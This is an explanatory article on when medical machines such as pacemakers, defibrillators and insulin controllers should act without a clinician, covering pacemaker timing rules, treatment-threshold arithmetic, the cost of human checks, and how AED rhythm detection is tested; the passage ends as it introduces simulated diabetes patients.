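# Automated clinical decisions: when a machine should act without waiting for a clinician

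## What it means for a machine to make a clinical decision

An automated clinical action is a treatment step that a machine chooses and carries out without a person approving it. Pacemakers and implantable defibrillators have worked this way for decades. Pacemakers stimulate the heart when a natural beat does not come in time, and defibrillators detect dangerous fast heart rhythms and treat them by pacing or shock. Automated insulin delivery systems connect a glucose sensor to a pump and adjust the dose every few minutes. Engineers have applied the same principle to anaesthetic gas, oxygen and blood-pressure drugs. Developers are now trying artificial intelligence (AI) on decisions that doctors used to make themselves, which has reopened the question of when a machine should act without waiting for a clinician.

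Most of the established machines are closed-loop devices, which measure a bodily variable and adjust treatment by themselves in response. According to the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance for manufacturers, *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), such a device has a sensor, a control algorithm and an actuator, which delivers the drug or energy. The patient's body completes the loop. For example, insulin from an insulin pump lowers the glucose that the sensor reads next, and that reading helps determine the next dose.

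### Four steps, and who takes them

A treatment decision has four steps: taking a measurement (sensing), working out what it means (classifying), settling on a response (choosing) and carrying out the response (acting). The division follows a framework from research on human operators. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) proposed the framework as a basis for deciding which functions of a system to automate and how far, with a separate scale for each function from fully manual to fully automatic. A bedside monitor may therefore be fully automatic in sensing and have no part in choosing.

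Three common arrangements differ in the steps that they leave to a person.

| Arrangement | Sensing and classifying | Choosing | Acting | The person's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Mostly machine | Person, with the machine's advice | Person | Decides each case |
| Supervised automation | Machine | Machine | Machine | Watches and can interrupt |
| Full automation | Machine | Machine | Machine | Sets goals and limits beforehand, reviews the record afterwards |

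The most important distinction is between the first row and the second. Software that drafts a prescription and waits for a doctor's click is decision support, even if the doctor almost never declines. If the software sends the prescription itself, that is an automated action, even if a doctor is watching the screen. An anaesthesia machine that adjusts the gas while an anaesthetist stands beside it belongs in the second row, and a pacemaker in a sleeping patient in the third.

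Real devices can be hard to place on either side of that line. Some automated external defibrillators, the portable units found in public buildings, analyse the heart rhythm and then prompt a bystander to press the shock button, while others deliver the shock themselves. The analysis may be identical in both. When a bystander presses the button, a human formally takes the last step, but an untrained person has little basis for overruling the advice, so the button press adds less human judgement than the table suggests.

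Regulators have begun to grade AI software on a similar scale. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper of August 2026 that sets no policy, covers software that generates text or other content. According to a summary by the consultancy Innolitics, *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the FDA paper describes four grades of independence: information that does not direct the user, information that directs an action, supervised action and fully autonomous action. It
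separately grades the harm that could result from relying on a wrong output. Separate scales make sense because wrong advice may do much more harm than an error by a fully autonomous function.

Choosing the goal is a separate decision that guides all four steps. A physician usually decides what heart rate or glucose level a device should aim for, and the device then handles each instance. FDA asks manufacturers to state whether the automated part also determines therapeutic objectives, such as the target level. A machine that picks its own target has taken over a larger decision than one that only pursues a target, although both would fall in the same row of the table.

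### From timer to decision

The earliest pacemakers sent pulses at a fixed rate whatever the heart was doing, so they did not decide anything. *Show, Don't Tell* (Komp, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the first battery-powered one used a metronome circuit to time the interval between beats. If the patient's own rhythm returns during fixed-rate pacing, the pulses compete with it, and one may land in the vulnerable period, a short phase of electrical recovery when a stimulus can set off a dangerous rhythm.

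Modern devices still pose this danger when they fail to detect a natural beat. *Logic Analysis of Arrhythmia Triggered by Pacemaker Special Functions* describes a 38-year-old woman whose pacemaker repeatedly missed natural atrial beats because they fell in a window when it was not sensing. The device paced the ventricle in its vulnerable period, and serious arrhythmia followed.

The engineer Barouh Berkovits invented the remedy, the demand pacemaker, which senses the heart's own activity and withholds its pulse if a beat has already occurred. Cardiologists describe the difference with a three-letter code for the chamber paced, the chamber sensed and the response to sensing. A VOO device paces the ventricle without sensing or responding to anything, while a VVI device paces and senses the ventricle and inhibits its pulse when it detects a beat. That added condition turned a timer into a machine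 that makes a decision, because its output now depended on the patient's state.

The old behaviour, fixed-rate pacing, remains as a fallback. Boston Scientific's *PACEMAKER System Specification* (2007) requires it when continuous electrical noise prevents the device from detecting whether the heart is beating. The manufacturer released the specification for teaching and research, not as the rules of any product.

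### One second in a dual-chamber pacemaker

A dual-chamber pacemaker has electrodes in an upper chamber of the heart (the atrium) and a lower one (the ventricle). In a healthy beat, the atrium contracts first and the ventricle follows after a short delay. The common DDD mode senses and paces both chambers to preserve that order.

Suppose that a physician sets the lower rate to 60 beats a minute. A minute has 60,000 milliseconds (ms), so the longest interval that the device should allow is 60,000 ÷ 60 = 1,000 ms. Boston Scientific gives these standard settings for the rest:

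- an atrioventricular (AV) delay of 150 ms, the time that the device waits after an atrial beat for the ventricle to follow;
- a ventricular refractory period of 320 ms, during which the device disregards signals in the ventricle after a ventricular beat;
- an atrial refractory period of 250 ms, which also starts at the ventricular beat;
- an upper rate of 120 a minute, which puts at least 500 ms between a ventricular beat and the next ventricular pulse.

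If the ventricle does not beat within 150 ms of an atrial pulse, the pacemaker stimulates it. The device then waits for the remaining 850 ms of the cycle.

If no beat arrives, the device paces the atrium at 1,000 ms and the ventricle at 1,150 ms. A patient whose heart produces no beats of its own gets this cycle all day.

*A beat arrives before the deadline.* Suppose the atrium beats by itself at 800 ms. The device cancels the atrial pulse due at 1,000 ms and starts a new AV delay that ends at 950 ms. It then paces the ventricle at 950 ms unless the ventricle beats by itself first, for example at 920 ms, in which case the device delivers no pulse.

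A pacemaker follows set rules when a beat arrives too early. If it senses an atrial signal at 300 ms, within the atrial refractory period of 150 to 400 ms, it logs the signal but does not cancel or trigger a pulse in response. A signal that early may be an echo from the other chamber or a beat that moves little blood. The pacemaker does respond to an atrial beat at 450 ms. The AV delay after that beat would end at 600 ms, but the upper rate limit means the pacemaker must wait until at least 650 ms to send a ventricular pulse. If it senses a ventricular beat at 600 ms with no atrial beat before it, it labels the beat a premature ventricular contraction and restarts the lower-rate clock from there.

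*A beat arrives late.* Now the ventricle beats naturally at 1,155 ms, five milliseconds after the pulse. The paced and natural beats merge into a single contraction, and the pulse was unnecessary. *Right ventricular lead sensing latency in pacemaker therapy* describes such collisions as unlikely to do the heart much harm, though the device may count them as paced beats and so mislead the physician who reads its log. A last-moment check before each pulse would not remove the problem, because a natural beat could still fall between the check and the pulse, as Komp and colleagues point out.

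The device carries out all four steps of a decision. It senses a voltage, classifies it (as a usable beat, a premature beat, a signal to disregard, or noise), chooses among an atrial pulse, a ventricular pulse and no action, and acts with a pulse of about 3.5 volts lasting 0.4 ms. In many patients, no action is the usual choice.

Manufacturers also differ over which beat they time the lower rate from. The 2007 specification uses ventricular beats in this mode, whereas Bodziock, Kozak and colleagues (2023), in *Rapid atrial pacing above the maximum sensor rate*, say that modern dual-chamber devices in DDD mode typically time from one atrial beat to the next. The two conventions give the same rate as long as the AV delay runs its full length. If the ventricle beats naturally after 120 ms instead of 150, a device that counts 850 ms from the ventricular beat paces the atrium 970 ms after the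 previous atrial beat, or about 62 times a minute. The difference is harmless, but it means that "set to 60" does not fully specify what the machine will do.

### Why nobody approves each beat

At 60 beats a minute, the heart completes 86,400 cycles a day, and each cycle has two deadlines, one for each paced chamber. A clinician who had to approve every ventricular pulse would have 150 ms each time to read the tracing and respond, for as long as the patient wore the device. The FDA lists tasks too fast for manual control among the reasons to build closed-loop devices.

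Speed is only part of the reason a pacemaker acts without waiting for a clinician. A clinician watching a screen would have no information that the pacemaker lacks, and would apply the same rule to the same signal less consistently. Human judgement is more useful in advance, when the physician approves the policy that the machine will apply to each beat. The physician chooses the mode, the rates, the delays and the voltage at which a signal counts as a beat, and can change all of them later by radio or magnetic link without surgery. In *Sudden shortening of the paced AV delay*, Pinter and Dorian (2015) describe a 74-year-old woman whose device was programmed with a range of 60 to 130 pulses a minute and an AV delay of 200 ms after a paced atrial beat and 180 ms after a natural one.

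This reasoning applies to other decisions only to the extent that they meet the same conditions. A prescription renewal can wait an hour, and a doctor who reads the chart may well have information that the software lacks.

### Two ways to be right and two ways to be wrong

A machine that must either act or hold back can make two kinds of error, and two measures describe how often it avoids them. Sensitivity is the share of cases needing action that the machine detects. Specificity is the share of cases not needing action in which it holds back. The table uses invented figures for a device that makes 100,000 checks, of which 100 call for treatment.

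| | Action needed | Action not needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine acts** | 99 (correct action) | 999 (needless action) |
| **Machine holds back** | 1 (missed case) | 98,901 (correct restraint) |

Sensitivity is 99 ÷ (99 + 1), or 99%, and specificity is 98,901 ÷ (98,901 + 999), also 99%. But 999 of the 1,098 actions, about 91%, were needless. The proportion is this high because the emergency is rare. Any device that watches continuously for an uncommon event can likewise have high sensitivity and specificity and still be wrong most of the times it acts.

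Designers can usually increase sensitivity by giving up some specificity, or the reverse, as a pacemaker's ventricular sensing threshold shows. The standard setting is 2.5 millivolts. At a higher threshold, the device misses small natural beats and paces unnecessarily, so specificity falls. At a lower one, it may detect muscle noise as a heartbeat and withhold a pulse the patient needs, so sensitivity falls. Pacemaker engineers call the threshold itself "sensitivity". In their usage, making a pacemaker more sensitive means lowering the threshold, which can reduce its statistical sensitivity to a missing beat.

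### Written rules and learned ones

A person wrote every rule in the one-second example. Software of this kind is a fixed algorithm, meaning that engineers write the rules and freeze them before the device reaches a patient. The rules may come from a mathematical model of the body or from a decision table in a clinical guideline. A learned model gets its behaviour from data instead. Developers give it many examples, or run it repeatedly in simulation, and a training procedure adjusts its internal numbers until the output scores well. Large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, are learned models. A learned model can be frozen too, so the two kinds of software differ in where their behaviour comes from and how far anyone can read it.

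Written rules have the advantage that people can inspect them. *End to End Verification and Validation with SPIN* (2013) reports a check of pacemaker rules with SPIN, a program that searches the states a model can reach for violations of a stated property. The rate limit and the refractory period held in all ten pacing modes examined. Such a proof covers the model of the rules but does not cover a broken lead or an unusual heart. *Real-Time Systems Modeling and Analysis* (2018) notes that pacemakers have still had software bugs.

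Written rules can also produce surprises. Bodziock and colleagues report a 74-year-old man whose pacemaker paced his atrium at 180 to 190 beats a minute, although its maximum sensor-driven rate was 130. A fast atrial rhythm had switched the device to another mode. One premature beat then fell in a window when the device was not sensing, so the timer ran on and the device paced the atrium just before that beat reached the ventricle. The late ventricular beat restarted the timer, and the pattern repeated. The episode lasted under 20 seconds and caused no symptoms. Every rule had worked as written, but together they produced a rate that nobody intended. The doctors could still reconstruct the sequence interval by interval from the stored recording, and the manufacturer's representative agreed with their account. They could also name the settings that would prevent a recurrence, though they chose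 not to change them.

Automating a clinical rule can also change the treatment patients receive. The FDA gives the example of a study in which staff use a decision table to adjust an infusion once an hour. A controller that follows the same table but adjusts the infusion more often delivers a different treatment, and the study's results may not apply to it.

Pacemakers are an unusually good test for learned models because the right answer is already known. Komp and colleagues generated 11,000 simulated pacing records, some correct and some with a missing or extra pulse, and trained a neural network to tell good actions from bad. They used the network's output as the reward for a second program, which learned to pace by trial and error. In 50,000 simulated steps for each of six heart conditions, the trained program made no pacing errors. The team also extracted its behaviour as a small diagram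 of states, which a pacemaker designer inspected. But the whole test covered less than three hours of heartbeats, all with clean signals, and the researchers concluded that current methods of this type "cannot guarantee safe operation in a medical device".

Their program learned a rule that engineers had already written. It is harder when no one can write the rule, as in reading a scan or judging whether a patient's account of chest pain is worrying. A learned model may be the only kind of software that works for these tasks, and there is no 35-page specification to check it against. Most devices with long records in patients use fixed algorithms, but most current disputes are about learned models. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way, so generative AI has no clinical record as a regulated device yet.

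## Weighing the cost of delay against the cost of a wrong action

Engineers who write a machine's rules or fit them to data must decide how likely a danger has to be before the machine acts, and whether a person should check first. Doctors face the same problem when they must treat a patient before they are sure of the diagnosis. They can use a rule from decision theory, which also works for machines once it includes the harm caused by waiting.

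### The treatment threshold

The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer introduced the treatment threshold in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1975, as *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* recounts. It is the lowest probability of disease at which treating is better than not treating, when no further test is available. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, derive it from the values of four outcomes: a sick patient with treatment (U1), a healthy patient with treatment (U2), a sick patient without it (U3) and a healthy patient without it (U4). If p is the probability that the patient is sick, the average value of each choice is:

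- treat: p·U1 + (1 − p)·U2
- do not treat: p·U3 + (1 − p)·U4

The benefit of acting, B, is what treatment adds for a sick patient, or U1 − U3. The harm of acting wrongly, C, is what treatment costs a healthy one, or U4 − U2. Treating is better when p·B is greater than (1 − p)·C, which rearranges to:

p > C ÷ (B + C)

If a treatment does nine times as much good to the sick as harm to the healthy, the threshold is 1 ÷ (9 + 1), or 10%. Just above that level, nearly nine in ten of the people treated do not need it, but treating them all still does more good than harm. A device can therefore be worth having even if most of its actions are needless, as they were for the imaginary device with 999 needless actions out of 1,098.

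Doctors often cannot put numbers on B and C. In *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024) rearrange the formula for such cases. Treatment is justified only if failing to treat a sick patient is at least (1 − p) ÷ p times as bad as treating a healthy one. Their example is a 40-year-old woman with bacteria in her urine, no symptoms, and a 6% chance of developing symptoms. Withholding antibiotics would have to be about 16 times as bad as giving them needlessly. They doubt that it is, and recommend watching and waiting.

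### Adding a human check

Suppose that a machine has detected a danger and p is above the threshold, so acting at once is better than doing nothing. A person could still check first. The check takes a time t and catches a share f of the false actions. Patients in real danger lose part of the benefit while they wait, and L(t) stands for that loss. The average results are:

- act at once: p·B − (1 − p)·C
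- check first: p·(B − L(t)) − (1 − p)·(1 − f)·C

Subtracting one from the other leaves two terms. Waiting pays only if:

(1 − p)·C·f > p·L(t)

A check is justified when the harm it prevents is greater than the benefit patients lose to the delay. It is therefore most useful when false alarms are common and harmful and the danger develops slowly.

Checkers also block some actions that the patient needed. If they wrongly block a share g of the true alarms, each of those patients loses whatever benefit was left after the delay, and the condition becomes:

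(1 − p)·C·f > p·[L(t) + g·(B − L(t))]

Even an instant check can do net harm under this condition, because g·B remains when L(t) is zero.

A human check may also make action worthwhile when p is too low for the machine to act alone. Pauker and Kassirer solved the equivalent problem for diagnostic tests in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). They derived a lower "testing" probability threshold and an upper "test-treatment" threshold. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the upper one, and test only in between. A human checker resembles a diagnostic test in that both have error rates and cause delay.

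The delay includes the time it takes to reach someone, which can be much longer than the time it takes to read a screen. *Delayed time to defibrillation after in-hospital cardiac arrest* covers 6,789 patients in US hospitals, where trained staff are close by. About 30% waited longer than the recommended two minutes for a shock.

### A shock for ventricular fibrillation

Ventricular fibrillation stops the circulation, so L(t) grows quickly. *Association Between Delay to First Shock and Successful First-Shock Ventricular Fibrillation Termination* (Stieglis, Verkaik et al., 2024) analysed 3,723 witnessed cardiac arrests in the Netherlands. Each extra minute between the emergency call and the first shock was associated with a 6% relative reduction in the chance of surviving to leave hospital, so a 50% chance would fall to 47% after one extra minute and about 27% after ten. The first shock ended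 the fibrillation in 93% of patients who received it within six minutes, but in only 75% of those who waited more than 16.

The chance of survival may fall faster when no one helps. In 84% of the Dutch cases, someone had started chest compressions before the ambulance came. By contrast, *Chain of Survival*, from the US cardiac arrest registry CARES, gives a fall in survival of 7 to 10% for every minute without compressions or a shock.

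The following figures are illustrative, except for the rate at which delay reduces survival. One point means one percentage point of survival, or one life in 100 patients. Suppose that a patient in fibrillation has a 50% chance of survival with an immediate shock and no chance without one, so B is 50 points. A wrong shock lowers survival by 1 point. The machine puts the probability of fibrillation at 95%, and a checker who takes one minute would catch 90% of the wrong shocks. For a patient in fibrillation, that minute lowers survival by 3 points. On average, the check saves 0.05 × 1 × 0.9, or 0.045 points, while the delay loses 0.95 × 3, or 2.85 points, which is about 63 times as much.

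The harm of a wrong shock is the least certain number here. *The Defibrillation Conundrum* (Clementy, Bodin and colleagues, 2021) describes how shocks can stun and injure heart muscle, and how a badly timed one can start fibrillation. It cites two large trials in which patients with an implantable defibrillator who received an inappropriate shock had at least twice the risk of death. But most inappropriate shocks come from a fast atrial rhythm that may worsen heart failure without any shock, so the trials do not show how many of the deaths the shocks caused. The conclusion holds despite this uncertainty, because at 95% the one-minute check would be worth the delay only if a wrong shock killed about 63 of every 100 people who received it.

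The check becomes useful when the machine is much less sure that the patient needs a shock. If the checker also blocks 2% of needed shocks, the same figures give thresholds of about 0.2% and 19% for the probability that a shock is needed. Between these thresholds, a one-minute check is worth the delay. Above 19%, the machine should shock at once.

### Antibiotics for suspected sepsis

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's own organs. In its most severe form, septic shock, blood pressure falls dangerously. Here the danger develops over hours, and the diagnosis is much less certain. Bae, Smith and Monogue (2022), in *A case–control study evaluating the unnecessary use of intravenous broad-spectrum antibiotics*, reviewed 218 emergency patients given these drugs for suspected sepsis. They judged that 35.9% had no bacterial infection. The remaining 64% is a generous estimate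 of p, because only 19.3% of all the patients had a confirmed infection and the others in that group had only a suspected one.

Vincent Liu and colleagues studied 35,000 adults at 21 emergency departments in California and estimated that each hour of delay in giving antibiotics added 0.3 percentage points to mortality in sepsis and 1.8 points in septic shock, according to MDedge's *Septic shock patients suffer most from delayed antibiotics*. At that rate, a ten-minute check would add 0.05 points in sepsis and 0.3 points in septic shock. The table uses two invented assumptions: that the checker catches half of the needless treatments, and that 100 needless courses do as much harm as one death.

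| Illustrative figures | Shock for fibrillation | Antibiotics, sepsis | Antibiotics, septic shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the danger is real (p) | 95% | 64% | 64% |
| Harm of a wrong action (C) | 1 point | 1 point | 1 point |
| Share of false actions caught (f) | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| Length of the check (t) | 1 minute | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Benefit lost by waiting, L(t) | 3 points | 0.05 points | 0.3 points |
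| Harm prevented, (1 − p)·C·f | 0.045 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Benefit lost overall, p·L(t) | 2.85 | 0.032 | 0.192 |

In sepsis without shock, the check prevents more than five times as much harm as it causes, but in septic shock the two amounts are nearly equal. The ten-minute delay also matters less than the quality of the checker. If timely antibiotics are worth 10 points to a patient who needs them, a checker who wrongly withholds them from more than about 2% of such patients cancels out the gain in the middle column. In practice doctors re-examine these patients, so a wrong refusal may only postpone treatment.

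Researchers disagree about how much delay matters. A review, *The early antibiotic therapy in septic patients*, cites a much steeper estimate, a 7.6% fall in survival per hour. At that rate, a ten-minute delay would lower survival by about 1.3 percentage points, and the check would not be worth the wait in either group. However, *Antimicrobials administration time in patients with suspected sepsis* reports no association between each hour of delay and mortality. *Time-to-antibiotics and clinical outcomes in patients with sepsis and septic shock* may explain part of the disagreement. Among its 3,035 patients, treatment within an hour was associated with clearly lower odds of death in those with septic shock (odds ratio 0.66), but the difference in those without shock (odds ratio 0.85) could have been due to chance.

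These results are all observational. Doctors tend to treat the sickest patients first, which can make speed look less useful than it is. *Optimal timing of antibiotics administration for sepsis or septic shock* compared patients who got antibiotics in the first hour, and those who got them in the second, with patients who waited more than three hours. The two early groups did about equally well. If that holds generally, a ten-minute delay early on does almost no harm.

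The Society of Critical Care Medicine (SCCM) applies similar logic in its *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026). It recommends antibiotics, ideally within one hour, for probable sepsis and for septic shock even when infection is only possible. For possible sepsis without shock, it suggests investigating rapidly, with up to three hours before antibiotics. If infection is unlikely and the patient is not in shock, it suggests deferring antibiotics and monitoring closely. Clinicians therefore get more time to check as p and L(t) fall. SCCM rates the evidence for each of these time limits as very low certainty. Software that flags possible sepsis could adjust the time it allows for review in the same way.

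### What repetition does to a small error rate

A machine that decides every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day and 105,120 a year. If it acts wrongly once in 10,000 decisions, the patient gets about ten wrong actions a year. To reduce that to one every ten years, the error rate would have to fall to about one in a million.

Engineers can reduce the number of false actions by making the device confirm a danger several times before it acts. If each reading is wrong once in 100 and the errors are independent, two readings in a row are both wrong once in 10,000, and three once in a million. But errors often share a cause. A cracked lead that produces electrical noise in one reading will probably produce it in the next. If a false reading has a 50% chance of repeating, a second reading only halves the number of false actions.

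Implantable defibrillators confirm a fast rhythm by counting short intervals between heartbeats. One setting requires 12 of 16 intervals to be short enough, and a slower one requires 30 of 40, which adds about five seconds at 200 beats a minute. The extra seconds also give the rhythm a chance to stop. Fibrillation rarely stops on its own, but most ventricular tachycardias (fast but organised rhythms) do within 30 seconds. Clementy and colleagues cite a trial in which the slower setting withheld 91% of treatments. The waiting inequality does not account for this because it is based on the assumption that a real danger persists until treated.

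Automatic confirmation can also remove the case for a human check. The imaginary device with 99 correct and 999 needless actions is right in 9% of its alarms. With the shock figures above, a one-minute human check would be worthwhile at that level. If five more seconds of automatic detection eliminated 90% of the false alarms, the delay would do 0.25 points of harm to a patient in fibrillation. Averaged over all alarms, the extra detection would prevent 0.82 points of harm and the delay would cause 0.02. About half of the remaining alarms would be real, far above the 19% beyond which a human check is no longer worthwhile. The extra detection would have to eliminate at least 57% of the false alarms to reach that level, and it could fall short if errors share a cause.

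### How delay makes a feedback loop oscillate

Delay can cause a device that continuously adjusts a treatment to do harm. For example, a simplified machine changes the infusion of a blood-pressure drug once a minute. The patient's pressure has been steady at 20 mmHg below the target. Each minute the controller changes the infusion by enough to remove the whole error, but it uses a reading that is one minute old.

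The first change brings the pressure to the target. But the controller still has the old reading of −20, so it increases the infusion again and the pressure rises to 20 above the target. The next reading was taken when the pressure was on target, so the controller changes nothing. The +20 reading arrives only after that. Minute by minute, the error is −20, 0, +20, +20, 0, −20, −20, 0, and the swings continue indefinitely even though nothing in the patient's condition is causing them.

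A gentler controller that removes half the error each minute avoids this. The sequence becomes −20, −10, 0, +5, +5, +2.5, 0, and the swings die away. In this model, a controller using a one-minute-old reading settles if it removes less than 100% of the error each minute. With a two-minute-old reading, the limit falls to about 62%. A controller that removes 80% therefore settles with a one-minute delay, but its swings grow with a two-minute delay.

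A nurse who takes a minute to approve each change adds a minute's delay to the control loop, which would become unstable even if every approval were correct. Engineers can compensate by making the controller respond more gently, but it then takes longer to correct a real fall in blood pressure. Drugs also take time to act, which adds further delay. Insulin given under the skin, for example, keeps lowering glucose for hours, so a controller that doesn't account for recent doses may give too much. These delays are another reason for clinicians to set targets and limits beforehand, as they do with pacemakers.

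### Where the arithmetic can mislead

The calculations depend on probabilities that may be wrong. Nixon and colleagues reanalysed a survey in which 553 medical practitioners widely overestimated the chance of disease, and a machine's estimates can also be wrong. A practical test is to vary the inputs and see whether the decision changes. In the fibrillation example, p could fall from 95% to 50% and an immediate shock would still be better than a one-minute check. In septic shock, a small change in almost any input reverses the answer, so the calculation cannot determine whether to act or wait.

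A designer can also count the same risk twice. Suppose a disease kills 20% of untreated patients, and treatment halves those deaths but kills 1% of everyone who gets it. The net benefit to a sick patient is 10 − 1, or 9 percentage points, so the threshold for the probability of having the disease is 1 ÷ (9 + 1), or 10%. If the machine instead forecasts the probability of death, Djulbegovic and colleagues show that the threshold is the harm of treatment divided by its relative effect, or 1% ÷ 0.5 = 2%. A designer who applied the 10% threshold to a forecast of death would withhold treatment from many patients who should have it.

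The patients may also differ from those in the data. Stieglis and colleagues excluded unwitnessed arrests and people with implantable defibrillators. *Association Between Time to Defibrillation and Survival in Pediatric In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* covers 477 children, and the time to the first shock made no detectable difference to their survival. This doesn't show that children can wait, because half of them got a shock within a minute, which left few long delays to compare, and the margin of error was wide enough to include the 6% loss per minute that the Dutch team measured. Felder and Mayrhofer (2017) extend the model in *Threshold analysis* to cover the risk that a treatment fails. If a shock works less often in some group of patients, B is smaller for them and the threshold is higher.

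Irreversible harm is harder to capture in an average. Doctors can limit C by stopping an unnecessary course of antibiotics once they find another cause, but they can't undo a shock. Waiting keeps the choice open, so it can be worth more than the inequality suggests. This argument applies only while the danger itself is reversible, and a patient in fibrillation can die during the wait.

Patients weigh the same outcomes differently. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a weight for how much a patient minds the harm of treatment compared with the harm of the disease. In the example with the 10% threshold, a patient who minds treatment harm twice as much should accept treatment only above 20%. No one can ask the patient in the seconds before a shock, so the physician has to ask beforehand and program the device accordingly. With the factory settings, every patient is treated according to the manufacturer's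 judgment of how much a needless shock matters.

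## Tests on recorded heart rhythms and simulated patients

Developers have to estimate how often a machine is right before it treats anyone, because whether it should act at once depends heavily on that. They test it on recordings from past patients, computer models of patients, or both. These tests can cover emergencies that nobody could ethically stage on a person, and developers can repeat them exactly after every software change. The reliability of the results depends on the quality of the recordings and models.

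### Building a library of heart rhythms

An automated external defibrillator (AED) classifies a heart rhythm as shockable or not from a few seconds of electrocardiogram (ECG), the trace of the heart's electrical activity. Developers measure its accuracy on recordings that doctors have labelled. *Fully Convolutional Deep Neural Networks with Optimized Hyperparameters* (2020) describes ten-second strips from 959 AED interventions in and around Paris. Three cardiologists labelled each strip independently, and the majority decided when they disagreed. For *Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system with integrated Analyze Whilst Compressing* (2024), Didon, Jekova and colleagues had three emergency physicians settle disagreements by consensus and left out any recording on which they could not agree. Leaving those out makes the labels more reliable but probably also removes some of the hardest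 cases.

The labels follow definitions from the American Heart Association (AHA). Ventricular fibrillation is "coarse" if the trace is more than 200 microvolts high and "fine" between 100 and 200. A trace that stays under 100 microvolts for more than four seconds counts as asystole, in effect a flat line.

The AHA published performance goals for each type of rhythm in 1997. Its 2005 guidelines left them unchanged, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *Performance Aspects Automated Rhythm Detection Capabilities AEDs*, and the FDA was still applying them two decades later. FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2025) covers the Jewel, a defibrillator worn in adhesive patches by adults at risk of cardiac arrest who cannot have or do not want an implant. The Jewel uses a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees fitted to data, and shocks automatically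 based on its output unless the wearer presses a button to defer the shock. FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2018) reports how the Powerheart family of AEDs performed in real rescues between 1999 and 2016.

| Rhythm | Correct output | AHA goal | Jewel (recordings) | Powerheart in the field (recordings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse fibrillation | Shock | over 90% | 99.5% (203) | over 93% (1,035) |
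| Rapid ventricular tachycardia | Shock | over 75% | 100% (53) | over 97% (58) |
| Normal rhythm | No shock | over 99% | 100% (135) | 100% (428) |
| Other organised rhythms | No shock | over 95% | 100% (51) | over 96% (965) |
| Asystole | No shock | over 95% | 97% (100) | over 99% (1,969) |
| Fine fibrillation | Shock | report only | 100% (133) | 56% (229) |

The AHA also sets a minimum number of recordings, because a device could score well on a few by luck. The minimum for coarse fibrillation is 200. If a device detects 90% of them, we can be 90% confident that its true sensitivity is at least about 0.90 − 1.28 × √(0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 200), or 87%. That matches the lower limit in the AHA's goals.

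### Why normal rhythm has the strictest goal

A wrong shock can do the most harm to someone whose heart is still pumping. One risk the FDA lists for the Powerheart is that it could shock a rhythm that sustains a pulse and cause fibrillation or cardiac arrest. For such a patient, the harm of acting wrongly (C) could be death.

A missed fibrillation usually does less harm because the device checks again, every two minutes in a conventional AED. At the 6% relative loss per minute that Stieglis and colleagues measured, a two-minute wait would reduce a 50% chance of survival to about 44%. *A review of progress and an advanced method for shock advice algorithms* (2022) also puts specificity first, even though this can delay shocks. A patient in asystole has no pulse for a shock to stop, which may be why the AHA accepts a lower specificity for asystole than for normal rhythm.

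Non-shockable rhythms are also more common. In the Powerheart's field recordings, they outnumbered coarse fibrillation and rapid tachycardia by about three to one.

### What a passing score leaves open

The AHA treats fine fibrillation as an intermediate rhythm and asks developers only to report the result, so a device can pass while missing much of it. The Powerheart's 56% may be a misprint, since the lower confidence limit FDA gives beside it is 66%, higher than the figure itself. The Jewel's 100% does not prove it is the better detector, because the two devices were tested on different recordings. *Rhythm Analysis during Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* makes the same point about algorithms for use during resuscitation, whose developers tested them on different mixes of rhythms and chose the recordings by different criteria. In *Reliability of old and new ventricular fibrillation detection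 algorithms*, Amann, Tratnig and Unterkofler (2005) ran every algorithm on public databases under the same conditions, one second at a time and without preselection.

Tests on a library of a few hundred recordings also provide little information about errors in continuous use. The Jewel made no mistakes on 135 normal rhythms, but FDA puts the lower confidence limit at 98%, so the true error rate could be as high as 2%. If the device classified every five-second segment separately, it would make 17,280 decisions a day, and a 2% error rate would mean about 346 false detections. The Jewel therefore requires several shockable segments in a row before it sounds an alarm, then analyses further and gives the wearer time to defer the shock. The study of wearers that supported its approval set a target of fewer than two inappropriate shocks per 100 patient-months, or about 52 million five-second segments,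 a rate too low for any rhythm library to confirm.

The AHA goals apply to clean ECG recordings, but chest compressions distort the signal. Didon and colleagues, whose team included staff of the manufacturer, studied an AED that starts its analysis during compressions. In 535 analyses of asystole, this first stage correctly found no shockable rhythm only 86.5% of the time. But it could not trigger a shock on its own. If it detected a shockable rhythm, compressions stopped and the device checked another five seconds of clean signal. The two stages together made no errors on asystole and detected 91.4% of fibrillation. The first stage also caused 118 needless pauses in compressions, typically ten seconds long, among 76 of the 271 patients analysed.

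Tests on recordings cannot show how people will handle the device. In the Powerheart's usability tests, 98 to 100% of participants delivered a shock. Yet the FDA lists 19 reported deaths between January 2014 and August 2016. The manufacturer traced 11 to users who had not properly removed the pads from their liner, and five to users who pressed the shock button before it began flashing. An earlier review of Boston's emergency services, summarised in AAFP's *Tips from Other Journals*, found a sensitivity of 81.0% and a specificity of 99.9% in the field. Slightly more than half of the 132 errors depended on the operator.

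### Simulated patients with type 1 diabetes

Developers can test an AED on recorded heart rhythms because the rhythm it analyses does not yet depend on its decision. An insulin controller's doses change the glucose level it will read next, so a past patient's glucose record is unsuitable because it reflects the insulin that patient received, not the controller's doses. *Efficient Closed Loop Simulation of Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas Systems* explains that checking the software's functions separately is not enough either, because the algorithm's safety depends on how it interacts with the patient's metabolism. Developers therefore need a simulated patient whose glucose level responds to the controller's doses.

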